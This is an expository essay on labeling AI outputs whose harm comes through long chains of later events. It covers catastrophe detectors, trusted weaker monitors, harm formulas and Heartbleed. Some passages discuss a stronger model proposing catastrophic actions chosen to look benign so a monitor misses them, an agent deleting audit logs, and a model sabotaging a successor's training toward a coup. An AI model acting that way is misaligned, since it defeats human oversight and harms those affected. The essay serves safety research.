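# Labeling AI outputs whose harm comes through long chains of later events

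## What the labeling task is and where it arose

Labeling an AI output for harm means deciding whether something an AI system produced, such as a text, a program, a piece of advice or an action on a computer, is harmful or harmless. Developers use these labels to train and test models and to block bad outputs. A careful reader can often label an output correctly from the output alone, but not when it looks harmless when it appears and causes large-scale harm only through a long series of later events.

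A short program might empty a working folder by reading the folder's name from a setting and deleting everything under that name, without checking that the setting has a value. The setting always has a value on the machine where the programmer tests the program. Two years later, another team copies the program into an installer for a hospital network. The setting is blank on some of the hospital's machines, so the program starts deleting from the top of the disk.

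Harm can also come from several technical answers combined. Someone might ask an assistant how to grow a common microbe, weeks later how to mill a powder, and later still how air moves through a large building. Textbooks cover all of this, and thousands of people ask each question for ordinary reasons. But together, the answers may give one person planning an attack much of what they were missing.

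In research on computer-using agents, which are AI systems that operate a computer by themselves, the output can be an action. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that cleans up log files, the computer's records of what happened on it. Nothing goes wrong that day, but when an audit comes, the auditors can no longer trace what happened.

Reading these outputs more closely would not settle their labels. A reviewer may well notice the missing check, but the harm depends on where the code ends up. A command that deletes old logs only clears clutter on a hobbyist's test machine, but on a bank's payment server it destroys evidence that an investigator will want. *Where did D go?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a line of code that would delete a computer's root directory but sits behind a condition that is never true. The writer would probably run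 it at home for five dollars but would refuse to approve it for a large codebase with many contributors, because somebody might later rewrite the code around it.

An output's setting includes whatever people later do with it. If an output does harm in one setting and none in another, a judge (the person or program that assigns the label) who sees only the output must give it the same label both times, and one of those labels will be wrong. Suppose agents run the same log-deleting command on 10,000 machines, and an auditor will later need the logs from three of them. A judge who sees only the command can flag all 10,000 runs and raise 9,997 false alarms, or flag none and miss the three harmful ones. Getting better at reading commands would not help, because the judge needs to know about the machines and what will happen to them.

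### The detector that the theory assumes

The labeling problem first appeared in this form in AI safety research as an assumption in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, a September 2024 post by Mark Xu for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC is a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Xu wanted to know how likely an AI system is to do something so bad that it must not happen even once.

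Xu's running example is a powerful engineering assistant, M. A user gives it a project description, x, and M(x) is the action it suggests in reply. C is a catastrophe detector, a program that takes the suggested action and returns 1 if the action would lead to large-scale harm and 0 if it would not. So C(M(x)) = 1 means that for this project description the assistant suggests something the detector flags, and

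P(C(M(x)) = 1)

is the chance of that happening when somebody draws x at random from a specified range of project descriptions. If one description in a billion leads the assistant to suggest a doomsday device, and the detector catches every such suggestion and nothing else, the probability is 10⁻⁹. Xu sets the bar for "catastrophic" high. Destroying all life on Earth is over it, while a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian has done something bad but not catastrophic in this sense. Xu also supposes that running C on every output in daily use would cost too much, so C is not a filter that stands between the assistant and the world.

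*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) states this in general, formal terms. There is a set X of possible inputs, a set Y of possible outputs, a probability distribution D over the inputs, a model M that maps each input to an output, and a "formal boolean property" C that maps each output to 0 or 1. The task is to estimate the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 when x is drawn from D. C doesn't have to concern harm, and in the paper's experiments it only checks whether the model's next token (a word or a fragment of one) is a particular token that Wu and Hilton chose beforehand. Anyone can check this instantly, without predicting later events.

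Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a developer could filter out a single dangerous token, and that the behaviors people fear probably involve long stretches of generated text or interaction with the outside world. They suggest that C can capture more complex properties. For example, "M writes buggy code" could be defined as the event that GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, reads the code, answers whether it contains bugs, and ends its answer with YES. A computer can evaluate this C, but it captures only GPT-4's assessment of the text. This C might well return 1 for the folder-emptying program, and the result would be the same whether the program ran on the programmer's own machine or the hospital's.

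Later work in the same line has set the labeling problem aside. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) still targets a single token, and in *Low probability estimation*, an October 2025 talk, Jacob Hilton still takes a specification of the catastrophe as given.

### What the detector would have to do

In an appendix to the 2024 post, Xu names two properties that C must have. It must have a reasonable chance of catching every output from M that people would consider a catastrophe, and it must be possible to find a useful M that almost never triggers C. The second property is needed because a detector that flags everything would have the first, but every useful M would trigger it.

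The two properties are hard to achieve together when an output's effects are delayed. A useful agent often deletes logs because disks fill up. A detector that flags every deletion would rule out the useful agent, while one that allows them all would miss the three harmful ones. To have both properties, the detector must distinguish those three from the rest.

Xu acknowledges that "we do not currently know how to construct a catastrophe detector" with those properties. ARC did not make building one a priority. Xu thought ARC was more likely to fail to find good estimation methods than to fail to find a specification of catastrophe worth estimating. That guess looks optimistic for delayed harm.

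Xu instead describes a default way one might try. A trusted but weaker AI system examines each action that the stronger system, M, proposes, with several advantages to make up for being weaker. It has more time to think, so it can go through the action piece by piece. It can ask M what each part is for and look for inconsistencies in the answers. It can also run its own experiments to check M's claims and test for side effects.

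These advantages help to different degrees in the three cases. More time helps with the folder program, because a patient reader can trace what happens when the setting is blank, though not predict whether anyone will run it that way. Questioning helps if M has information it has not mentioned, but M may have no more information than anyone else about what the person who asked for the technical answers will do in six months. Experiments help if the side effects appear while the experiment is running. The trusted system could delete the logs on a copy of the payment server, watch the copy for a week, and find only that it has more free disk space.

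Xu worries that a much smarter M might propose a catastrophic action that the weaker system has no chance of recognizing, and that the weaker system might mistake harmless actions for catastrophes. ARC hopes to address this by separating actions that look benign because they are benign from actions that M chose because they look benign. In both of Xu's worries, the detector misinterprets the action. Delayed harm is a different problem, because a detector can interpret the action correctly and completely and still be unable to label it, even if M is hiding nothing.

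Wu and Hilton add a requirement that fits delayed harm even less well. They say in a footnote that catching a model that only pretends to be safe would require a definition of catastrophe so demanding that no model could meet it by accident. But a model can leave out a check by accident, and that omission can do a great deal of damage through a long chain of later events.

### Where the forecast comes in

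The difficulty is in the definition of C. Xu assumes a detector that can tell whether an action "will result in large-scale harm", and ARC's companion post of October 2024, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, uses the same idea with "would" in place of "will". In that post, C must also be computable. A person can evaluate a computable property of the output today from the output alone, but an action's results depend on events that have not happened yet. The formal statement therefore describes something different from its English gloss, and connecting the two requires a forecast.

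Xu comes close to this point in another footnote, conceding that it might be difficult to judge M(x) without seeing x and noting that the detector could be given x too. That would help when the user has supplied the relevant facts, for instance in a project description that mentions next spring's audit, but not when the user left them out or never knew them.

The assumption is older than Xu's post. BlueDot Impact's *BlueDot Narrated*, a podcast of readings on AI safety, describes two restricted settings for alignment research in an episode on earlier work by the research group Redwood Research. In one, each decision is too small to be catastrophic on its own, though it may be hard for people to oversee. In the other, the stakes are high, but people can easily assess how good any particular action is. Deleting the payment server's logs fits neither setting, because one such action can matter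 enormously and nobody can easily assess it at the time.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since restated its plans without closing the gap. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes building C from several copies of GPT-5 that deliberate together and investigate the model's output, and acknowledges that the result would be imperfect. A footnote allows C to return a probability of catastrophe instead of 0 or 1. C could then give the log-deleting command an accurate label of three in 10,000, but only if someone knew that figure.

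*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), which gives one researcher's view of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) work, lists what the group's plan still needs. One item is a mathematically well-defined function that gives goodness scores to "model outputs (or perhaps states of the world)", which the researcher considers the most neglected part of the agenda. A function that scores states of the world can score the failed audit directly, while one that scores outputs has to predict that the deletion will lead to it. The researcher says ARC also wants to estimate indirect disasters, such as a model sabotaging the training of a newer model, which may then carry out a coup.

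ARC's executive director writes in *Returning to ARC* that even people who are optimistic about today's oversight methods typically expect them to fail eventually, when people cannot recognize malicious behavior even after someone points it out. The director is writing about very capable systems, but delayed harm can put people in much the same position today, even with simple systems. An engineer who is shown the deletion command will know exactly what it does but have no idea whether it will matter.

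### Terms for a verdict about the future

From here on, an *output* is anything an AI system produces that can affect the world, including actions. A judge gives each output a *label*: harmful, harmless or undetermined. Xu's detector is a program that acts as a judge, but it cannot label an output undetermined. The later events through which an output leads to harm form a *causal chain*, and each event is a link. In the payment server example, the deletion might be followed by a theft by an employee, then by an auditor's failure to reconstruct the payments, and then by further thefts.

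The *horizon* is how far into the future the label is meant to cover, in time or in steps. Deleting those logs is harmless with a horizon of one day but may be harmful with a horizon of two years. Two judges who have not agreed on a horizon can therefore choose different labels even if they agree on every fact.

A *world model* predicts what will happen next, given the current state and an action. Chen and colleagues use a large language model as their world model. They give it a description of the agent's screen and the action the agent proposes, and it describes what should happen immediately and what may follow during the rest of the task. Other world models run step by step, using each predicted state to predict the next. One simulated future of this kind is called a *rollout*.

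A judge assigns a *foresight label* before the consequences happen, and a *hindsight label* after observing or simulating them. An engineer who reviews the folder program the day it is written gives it a foresight label, while an investigator who finds it after the hospital's machines have failed gives it a hindsight label. Because simulated consequences count, a judge with a world model can simulate the deletion and the later audit, then assign a hindsight label the same day. Such a label can be wrong about what actually happens, even if it is right about the simulation.

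## Deciding what the label asserts

The horizon is only one of the things a judge has to fix before labeling an output. The others are which harm counts, what would have happened without the output, how to treat the choices other people make later, and the probability at which the label turns to "harmful". Most of this fits into one formula:

harm(y, s) = P(H within T | do(y), s) − P(H within T | do(y₀), s)

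Here y is the output, and s is the situation, or everything the judge knows about where the output is going. H is the harm, T is the horizon, and y₀ is the *baseline*, or what would have happened without the output. P(A | B) is the probability of A given B. The result is how much the output raises the chance of the harm, and it is negative if the output makes the harm less likely.

Suppose an assistant writes the folder-emptying program for a software company and leaves out the check. If the assistant withheld the program, the company would pay an engineer $10,000 to write and test one with the check, so the engineer's version is y₀. H is a disaster in which a program written for this job destroys data and does $1 billion of damage, and T is five years.

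The term do(y) means that somebody puts the program in place regardless of the circumstances that usually lead to such programs. This differs from observing y, because those circumstances can themselves cause harm. Companies that ask for a quick deletion script may also tend to have messy systems and untested backups, and they would lose data more often than other companies even if the script were perfect. A judge who looked up how often disasters follow such scripts would blame the script for losses that those conditions caused. To work with do(y), the judge takes a causal model of the company, replaces the rule that determines whether the script appears with the constant "present", and leaves everything else unchanged. Observing y and setting it with do(y) would give the same number if s contained every relevant fact about the company, but it rarely does.

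H needs to be an event that somebody could later confirm or rule out. A broader H, such as the loss of any file on any machine, is much more probable and much less harmful, so the judge needs a different threshold.

A longer horizon can only raise the first probability in the formula, since a disaster within two years is also a disaster within five. But it can also raise the second. If the company's own engineers would have made the same mistake by year ten, the program may look less harmful over ten years than over five.

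### From six links to a label

Releasing the program costs harm(y, s) × $1 billion on average, and withholding it costs $10,000. The two costs are equal when harm(y, s) is 10,000 / 1,000,000,000, or one in 100,000, so the label is "harmful" when harm(y, s) is above that threshold.

One causal chain from the program to the disaster has six links. Another team copies the program into its installer for a hospital network. Nobody on that team adds the check. The setting is blank on some of the hospital's machines. The installer has permission to delete everything it can reach, including the shared drive with the patient records. The backups fail. The hospital cannot rebuild the records fast enough to keep the damage below $1 billion.

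If the judge gives each link a probability of 0.1, the probability of the whole chain is 0.1⁶, or 10⁻⁶. The engineer's version has the check, so its own risk is close to zero and the whole 10⁻⁶ counts as harm. The average loss is $1,000, well under the $10,000 cost of withholding, so the program is harmless. But if each link's probability is really 0.2, the chain is 64 times as likely, at 6.4 × 10⁻⁵. The average loss is then $64,000, and the program is harmful.

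The label changes when the average probability of a link crosses about 0.147. Hardly anyone could say whether the chance that a team will overlook a missing check is closer to 0.1 or 0.2, and this judge would have to make six estimates that precise.

Each of the six numbers must also be the probability of that link given that the earlier links have happened. A hospital that leaves settings blank probably doesn't test its backups much either. If a judge uses the rate at which backups fail at hospitals in general, that number will be too low for this hospital, and the product of the six numbers will be too low as well.

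The calculation so far covers only one way to reach H. The same program could end up in a payroll system or a port's cargo software, and the formula asks for the probability of H by any route. The judge has to add the chains up. Ten chains at 10⁻⁶ each are enough to reach the threshold, although each of them looks harmless alone. (The sum counts a future twice if two chains complete in it, so it is an upper limit.)

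Overlooking chains has the same effect as underestimating links. Suppose each of the six links could happen in two ways, each with a probability of 0.1 and never both at once. There would then be 64 (2⁶) chains with a probability of 10⁻⁶ each, or 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ in total. Doubling the probability of every link in a single chain gives the same result. A judge who imagines only the hospital story may therefore give an estimate that is too low by a factor of 64, even if they judged that story correctly. Running many rollouts of a world model and counting those that end in H avoids having to list the chains, provided the model can produce them.

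The baseline matters just as much. Suppose that, without the assistant's program, the engineer would have left out the check nine times in ten. With link probabilities of 0.2, the baseline would carry a risk of 5.76 × 10⁻⁵, the difference would shrink to 6.4 × 10⁻⁶, and the program would again be labeled harmless. The hospital would be in as much danger as before, and the label would mean only that withholding the program does little to protect the hospital.

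The threshold of 10⁻⁵ also treats a dollar of damage and a dollar saved as equal, which a judge might not want. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) lets a decision-maker count each unit of expected harm 1 + λ times as heavily as a unit of benefit, where λ is the decision-maker's aversion to harm. This lowers the threshold to 10⁻⁵ / (1 + λ). With λ = 9, the threshold is 10⁻⁶, which even the chain with links at 0.1 just reaches.

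Whatever the weighting, the judge should calculate the result rather than rely on intuition. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) note in *Quantifying Harm* that people sometimes treat tiny probabilities as zero and sometimes exaggerate them. In their driving example, most people prefer a driverless car that travels at the speed limit, even after learning that a slower one would halve a one-in-a-million risk of death. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, by contrast, many Americans drove instead of flying, and more people died as a result. Beckers and colleagues suspect that people discount risks that are familiar to them. Deletion scripts are very familiar to engineers, so an engineer's sense that a one-in-100,000 risk is negligible is weak evidence that it is.

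### When either of two outputs would have been enough

Suppose the hospital installer contains two of the assistant's programs, both with the same flaw. They start at the same moment, and either one is certain to wipe the shared drive by itself. Replacing the first program with a safe version leaves the probability of disaster at 1, because the second still wipes the drive, so the first program's harm is 1 − 1 = 0. The second program's harm is 0 for the same reason. Both programs get the label "harmless" even though the records are lost.

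Changing the *unit of judgment* solves this problem. The unit is whatever receives the label, whether that is one output, a set of outputs or a whole sequence of actions. If the judge treats the two programs as a pair and replaces both, the drive survives, so the pair's harm is 1 − 0 = 1.

The same answer appears in the formal literature on causation. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, considers a forest fire that follows both a dropped match and a lightning strike, either of which would have started it alone. Under his definition, the match and the lightning together are the cause, and each is only part of it. Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, adopt the same definition and point out that methods that only test whether the outcome would have changed without an event miss such cases.

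The problem is harder when one program acts before the other. If the first program wipes the drive and the second starts a minute later and finds nothing to delete, the first did the damage. But the formula still gives it zero, because the second would otherwise have wiped the drive. Richens et al. and Beckers et al. define harm differently, but both have a way to blame the first program.

Richens and colleagues compare what happened with what would have happened under a default action, such as withholding the program. The harm is how much better off the person would have been under the default, and cases where the person would have been worse off count as zero. When one event forestalls another, as when one program deletes records that a second would otherwise have deleted, they compare along selected causal paths only. The judge would ignore the first program's effect on the second and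 assume that the second still deletes nothing, as actually happened. The records would then have survived without the first program, so the first program did harm.

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) start from a default utility, a level of well-being the person could reasonably expect. An event harms someone if the outcome is worse than this default and the event, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome instead of a better one. To test for causation, the judge changes the event while holding any chosen facts as they actually were. If the judge holds fixed that the second program deleted nothing, the first program is again the cause. When both programs run at once, holding the second one's deletion fixed doesn't save the drive, so only the pair does harm. The method of selected paths also gives zero for each program separately in that case, and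 a judge would have to treat the pair as a single action.

The two groups disagree about a medical example. A disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who survive | 80% | 80% |
| Change in the chance of death, compared with no treatment | −30 points | −30 points |
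| Patients harmed, according to Richens and colleagues | 0% | 10% |
| Patients harmed, according to Beckers and colleagues | 16% | 20% |

The second row shows the formula's result when H is death. The result is the same for both treatments, because the patients whom treatment 2 saves cancel out the ones it kills. Richens and colleagues don't let lives saved offset deaths. Half of the 20% whom treatment 2 kills would have lived without it, so it harms 10%. Beckers and colleagues also compare each treatment with the other one. Treatment 2 would have cured four-fifths of the 20% who die after treatment 1, so treatment 1 harms 16%. They count everyone whom treatment 2 kills as harmed, because it kills them before the disease can.

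A program's effects could cancel out in the same way if it prevented disasters at some hospitals and caused them at others. The formula might then give zero or less, in which case a judge should report the gains and losses separately. Outcome statistics aren't enough for this, because the judge also needs a causal model of which hospitals would have been fine without the program.

Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody does no harm, and that the freedom to select paths lets a modeler tailor the result. Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a point of comparison, and that any action is trivially harmless compared with itself. They then direct the complaint at Beckers and colleagues' own definition, in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, using the case of a drowning soldier. An officer decides against a rescue, and an enemy sharpshooter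 kills the soldier. If the officer had attempted the rescue, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier. The definition allows the judge to imagine a rescue attempt while holding fixed that the second sharpshooter never fired. The soldier lives in that imagined case, so under the definition the officer's decision did harm, even though the soldier would have died either way.

For a foresight label on a single output, the approach with a default action seems the better fit, because the judge is choosing between releasing the output and withholding it, and withholding is the default. The judge should write down the default and any selected paths before seeing the answer, which removes much of the freedom that Beckers and colleagues worry about. Their own definition is more useful to an investigator who knows what happened and wants to find out which events caused it. Even then, the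 model has to be small. Woydt and colleagues show that their algorithm, which is guaranteed to find every cause of an event, is practical for models of up to 15 variables, and a chain of six links with two versions each already uses 12.

### Where courts cut the chain

Courts also have to decide when a chain of events is too long for the defendant to be liable. English-speaking legal systems usually do this in two steps, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains. The first is the "but-for" test, which is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. This is the same comparison as in the formula, but made in hindsight, and it fails in the same case, when two people each culpably do something that would have been enough alone to cause the harm. Courts then depart from the test and hold both people liable.

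The second step, "proximate cause", limits liability to some of the acts that pass the first. American courts generally excuse a careless defendant if the accident was not "reasonably foreseeable", according to Grady (2013). *Causation and Foreseeability* gives *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* as the classic case. Railroad guards helped a man onto a moving train and knocked a package out of his arms. It contained fireworks, which exploded, and some scales farther along the platform fell on Helen Palsgraf, who sued the railroad and lost.

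Foreseeability is a test of whether a reasonable person would have seen this kind of accident coming. An experienced engineer could foresee that a program with no check might someday wipe a disk, whether the probability of each link was 0.1 or 0.2, so foreseeability can't serve as a threshold.

Courts treat the length of a causal chain as important in itself. A FindLaw entry quotes legal scholar Robert Cooter describing causation under this doctrine as a "decaying transitive relation", meaning that responsibility fades as the chain grows. In the harm formula, length reduces expected harm only through the probabilities of the links, so six links at 0.9 each still have a combined probability of 0.53.

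Courts may also find that another person's act broke the causal chain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a later act relieves the first person of liability if it is voluntary, independent and highly culpable, which usually means intentional. Carelessness is usually not enough. The team that copied the program without reading it would therefore not break the chain, but a saboteur who blanked the hospital's settings would. An existing weakness, such as a setting that has always been blank, does not break the chain, but a later freak natural event can.

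A judge who labels outputs should count harm that comes through a saboteur's deliberate act, even though courts can stop there. Courts are assigning responsibility, and they can hold the saboteur responsible. The label is meant to prevent the disaster, and the records are just as lost if somebody wiped them on purpose. Harm from hazardous knowledge usually involves a deliberate attacker, so a judge who stopped counting there would label nearly all help to attackers harmless. The formula should treat other people's choices as events with probabilities, including a careful reviewer's choice to add the check.

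California's SB 53 (2025) applies legal ideas of this kind to AI. It requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This definition specifies H fairly well, but it sets no time horizon and no probability at which a risk becomes material. It also applies to a developer's work on a model rather than to a single output.

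The hospital disaster would probably fall outside the act even at $2 billion. The act covers only incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes its developer's or user's control, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as theft. A model that omits a check from a script a programmer asked for does none of these things. A judge who used the act's definition would therefore miss most accidents of this kind.

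The statute's baseline is worth borrowing, however. The act excludes information that the public can already get "in a substantially similar form" elsewhere, as long as that other source is not itself a foundation model, the kind of broadly trained model that underlies chatbots. Without that last condition, two developers whose models gave out the same dangerous answer could each point to the other, and both would be in the clear. (How much one answer adds to what people can already find is hard to measure.)

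Other wordings exclude harms much earlier in the chain. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* contrasts the act with New York's RAISE bill as it then stood, which required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. An event with a chance of 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ is not probable, even though the expected loss in the example is more than six times the cost of preventing it.

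### When to leave the label undetermined

If the judge can say only that each link is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.2, harm(y, s) could be anything from 10⁻⁶ to 6.4 × 10⁻⁵, a range that includes the threshold of 10⁻⁵. The judge may still be able to determine the label, given a view about which end of the range is more likely. Suppose either all six links are at 0.1 or all six are at 0.2. The average harm is above the threshold if the probability of the second case is more than one in seven. A judge who thinks the two cases are equally likely gets an average of 3.25 × 10⁻⁵ and should label the program harmful.

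"Undetermined" is the right label when the judge cannot defend an answer even to that easier question because facts are missing, such as who will reuse the program. If judges disagree about which horizon or baseline to use, more facts won't help. They have to choose one or give a separate label for each choice.

An undetermined label should come with the range of estimates and the link that contributes most to that range, so that somebody can investigate it. Sometimes one fact is enough to settle the label. If the company confirms that the program can delete files only inside its own folder, the probability of the fourth link might drop to 0.001. With the other five links at the pessimistic 0.2, the chain's probability is then 3.2 × 10⁻⁷, and the judge can call the output harmless without learning anything more about the hospital, as long as the other chains also need that link. The company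 could also impose the restriction itself, which may take less work than investigating.

Someone still has to decide what to do with the output in the meantime. Holding it back makes sense if a delay would cause few problems. Otherwise, the company could release it to a few machines where a mistake is easy to undo. Developers should not label undetermined outputs harmless, because a detector trained on those labels would learn to pass cases that nobody could judge. They can store these outputs separately, record the date on which the horizon ends, and replace the label once someone has seen what the program did.

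## Labeling code that contains subtle flaws

In December 2011 a contributor added a small feature to OpenSSL, the free library that many web servers use to encrypt their connections. The feature lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first sends a short message, called a heartbeat, with a number that gives the message's length, and the second sends the message back. But the code never compared that number with the message's actual length. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 65,535, and get back that byte followed by about 64 kilobytes of whatever was next to it in the server's memory. That could include passwords or the private key that a server uses to prove its identity.

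Several other things had to happen before this flaw, Heartbleed, did any damage. Another developer reviewed the code and missed the problem. OpenSSL released the code in March 2012 as part of version 1.0.1. Website operators installed that version and mostly left heartbeats on, because that was the default. About two years later, researchers at Google and the Finnish security company Codenomicon independently found the flaw. When OpenSSL announced it in April 2014, the internet research firm Netcraft estimated that around half a million websites were vulnerable. Within days, someone used the flaw to steal about 900 social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency.

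In 2012, a judge could have checked the heartbeat code for flaws by comparing it with its *specification*, a precise statement of what a program must or must not do. The published standard for heartbeats required the receiver to discard any message whose stated length was too large, and the code didn't do that. But the judge could not have told from the code and the standard how much harm the flaw would do. The code was harmless on servers with heartbeats turned off, and the harm elsewhere depended on who would install the new version, what their servers would have in memory and who would find the flaw first.

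If a version without the flaw would carry almost no risk, the harm formula splits in the same place:

harm(y, s) ≈ P(F | y) × P(H within T | F, s)

F means that the code has the flaw. The first factor, the probability of F, depends on the code and its specification. The second, the probability that the flaw leads to harm, depends on the setting. In the hospital example, if every link has a probability of 0.2, the second factor is 6.4 × 10⁻⁵. With a threshold of 10⁻⁵, the judge can then label the program harmless if the probability of such a flaw is below about 16%.

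Review, testing, static analysis and proof help to estimate the first factor. If the judge can show that the first factor is close enough to zero, the second hardly matters, so the judge doesn't have to forecast what a hospital will do in two years.

### How often working code is flawed

A judge needs some idea of how common flaws are before looking at a particular program. In *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) had 11 language models write the server side of 28 web applications, each in 14 programming frameworks, for a total of 392 tasks. They tested whether each program worked, then attacked it with exploits that security experts had written for that application.

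The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, produced a program that worked and withstood the attacks in 35% of its attempts. Another OpenAI model, o1, wrote working programs more often, 60% of the time, but many were insecure. For each model, the attacks exposed serious flaws in roughly half of the programs that had passed the ordinary tests.

These are early-2025 models, and current ones are far better programmers, so half is probably too high a starting point for code from a leading model today. However, the true rate for the tested models could be higher than measured, but not lower, because a successful attack shows that a program is insecure and a program that withstood these attacks may still be vulnerable to others.

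### Review by people and by AI

A reviewer reads the code and considers what they know about its purpose. If they find a flaw and can demonstrate it, that settles the first question. A review that finds nothing makes a flaw less likely but doesn't rule one out.

How much a reviewer's approval lowers the chance of a flaw depends on how many flawed programs the reviewer usually catches. Suppose half of all programs are flawed, and a reviewer catches 80% of the flawed ones and never raises a false alarm. Out of 100 programs, 50 are flawed, and the reviewer misses 10 of those. The reviewer therefore passes 60 programs, of which about 17% are flawed, slightly above the 16% limit in the hospital example. If a second reviewer caught 80% of the remaining flawed programs, only two of the 52 programs that passed both reviews would be flawed, or about 4%. But this assumes that the second reviewer doesn't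 tend to miss the same flaws as the first, which is doubtful for two people with the same training and more doubtful for two copies of the same AI model.

AI reviewers now find flaws that people long overlooked. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown high-severity flaws in open-source libraries with little or no prompting, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). VentureBeat noted that the flaws had gone undetected through decades of expert review and millions of hours of automated testing.

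Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, reviewed more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May 2026 it had reported 23,019 flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of those 6,202 reports. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) described real flaws, but confirmed only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical.

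The model overrated the severity of nearly a third of the real flaws it had found. It was much more reliable on whether the code was flawed than on how bad the flaw was. This is roughly what one would expect, since the model had the code but had to guess a good deal about how people use it. A developer who trains a detector on such reports should therefore keep the two judgments separate.

Both percentages measure *precision*, the share of flagged cases that are harmful. They don't give the model's *recall*, the share of harmful cases that it flags, because nobody knows how many flaws it missed. One way to estimate recall is to give a reviewer old versions of programs with flaws that people have since found and fixed. With an AI reviewer, this works only if its training data didn't include the announcements of those flaws, and it almost certainly did for a flaw as famous as Heartbleed.

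In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found "something fishy" about the Glasswing data, because almost nobody had patched the flaws and Anthropic would not release the details. Anthropic reported that maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had disclosed to them. It said that most were still within the usual 90-day period for a fix, that it was probably missing some patches, and that maintainers were overloaded, with some asking it to slow down. These reasons are plausible, and publishing details of unpatched flaws would help attackers, but outsiders still could not check most of the labels. Even a correct label does not prevent harm until somebody installs a patch.

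### Testing with random inputs

A fuzzer is a program that repeatedly runs another program on random or slightly altered inputs and watches for failures. It needs a working copy of the program and a way to recognize a failed run, which testers call an oracle. The simplest oracle checks whether the program crashed. When a fuzzer finds a failure, it has the input that caused it, so anyone can repeat the run and confirm the label.

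A long series of clean runs puts a limit on how common failures are. If the program fails on a fraction p of the fuzzer's inputs, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. That falls below 5% when p is more than about 3/n. After 10 million clean runs, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than three in 10 million such inputs cause a failure. The trouble is that attackers don't choose their inputs at random. If a program misbehaves only when eight particular bytes have one exact value, a fuzzer that guesses 10,000 times a second would need about 58 million years on average to hit it. (Modern fuzzers do better than this when the program checks the bytes one at a time, because they can see that a partial match makes the program run different code.)

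Almost any heartbeat with a random length would have triggered Heartbleed, but a server usually doesn't crash when it sends back too much memory, so a fuzzer that only detected crashes would have missed the bug. In 2015 the journalist Hanno Böck fuzzed the old OpenSSL code while using a tool that stops a program when it reads memory it shouldn't, and found Heartbleed in about six hours.

No such tool helps with the folder-emptying program. When the setting is blank, it deletes the whole disk and may well exit normally, because the code ran as written. This is a logic bug, a conflict between what software does and the unwritten rules about how it should behave. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) points out that such bugs rarely cause the kinds of failure that automated tools detect. Anthropic's researchers tried four ways of using language models to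 find them, and the simplest worked best. A language model can often infer the unwritten rule, in this case that the program shouldn't erase the whole disk, while a fuzzer needs somebody to write the rule down.

### Static analysis and Rice's theorem

A static analyzer examines code without running it. It might trace a number that came from the network through every path in the program and raise a warning if the program uses it as a length without checking it first. In principle this covers inputs that no tester would think of. But analyzers rely on rules about what to look for, and the commercial analyzer Coverity missed Heartbleed because its rules didn't identify the length as coming from outside the program. Programs often have to reorder the bytes of numbers that arrive over a network, so Coverity's engineers added a rule that treats this reordering as a sign that a number is untrustworthy.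 With that rule, Coverity found the flaw.

Vero and colleagues decided against static analyzers for their benchmark, partly because these tools raise false alarms and miss real flaws, including whole classes of them. An analyzer also has to support the code's language and framework. A judge can use an analyzer's warnings to decide where to look, but getting no warnings is only weak evidence that the code is safe.

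Better engineering can reduce these errors but can't remove them all. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties that depend only on what a program does, not on how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no checker can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

No program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever delete a file. Suppose such a checker existed. For any program P, we could write a second program that runs P inside a simulation where it can't touch real files, then deletes one real file after P finishes. This second program deletes a file if and only if P finishes, so the checker would reveal whether P ever finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P.

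This rules out a perfect catastrophe detector of the kind Xu describes, at least if the outputs can be arbitrary programs and the detector must always answer 0 or 1. It does not rule out a checker that sometimes raises false alarms or answers "undetermined", or a proof about a particular program. For example, anybody can see why a three-line program that prints a greeting will never delete a file. Most programs that people want to use are far more complicated, but their programmers generally had some reason to think they would work, and a proof can often make that reason precise.

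### Proofs for 123 libraries

For a formal proof, someone writes a specification and a mathematical model of the machine that runs the program. Then a person or an AI writes a proof that the program meets the specification on that model. A small program called a proof checker verifies every step, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof. Martin Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model makes things up, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

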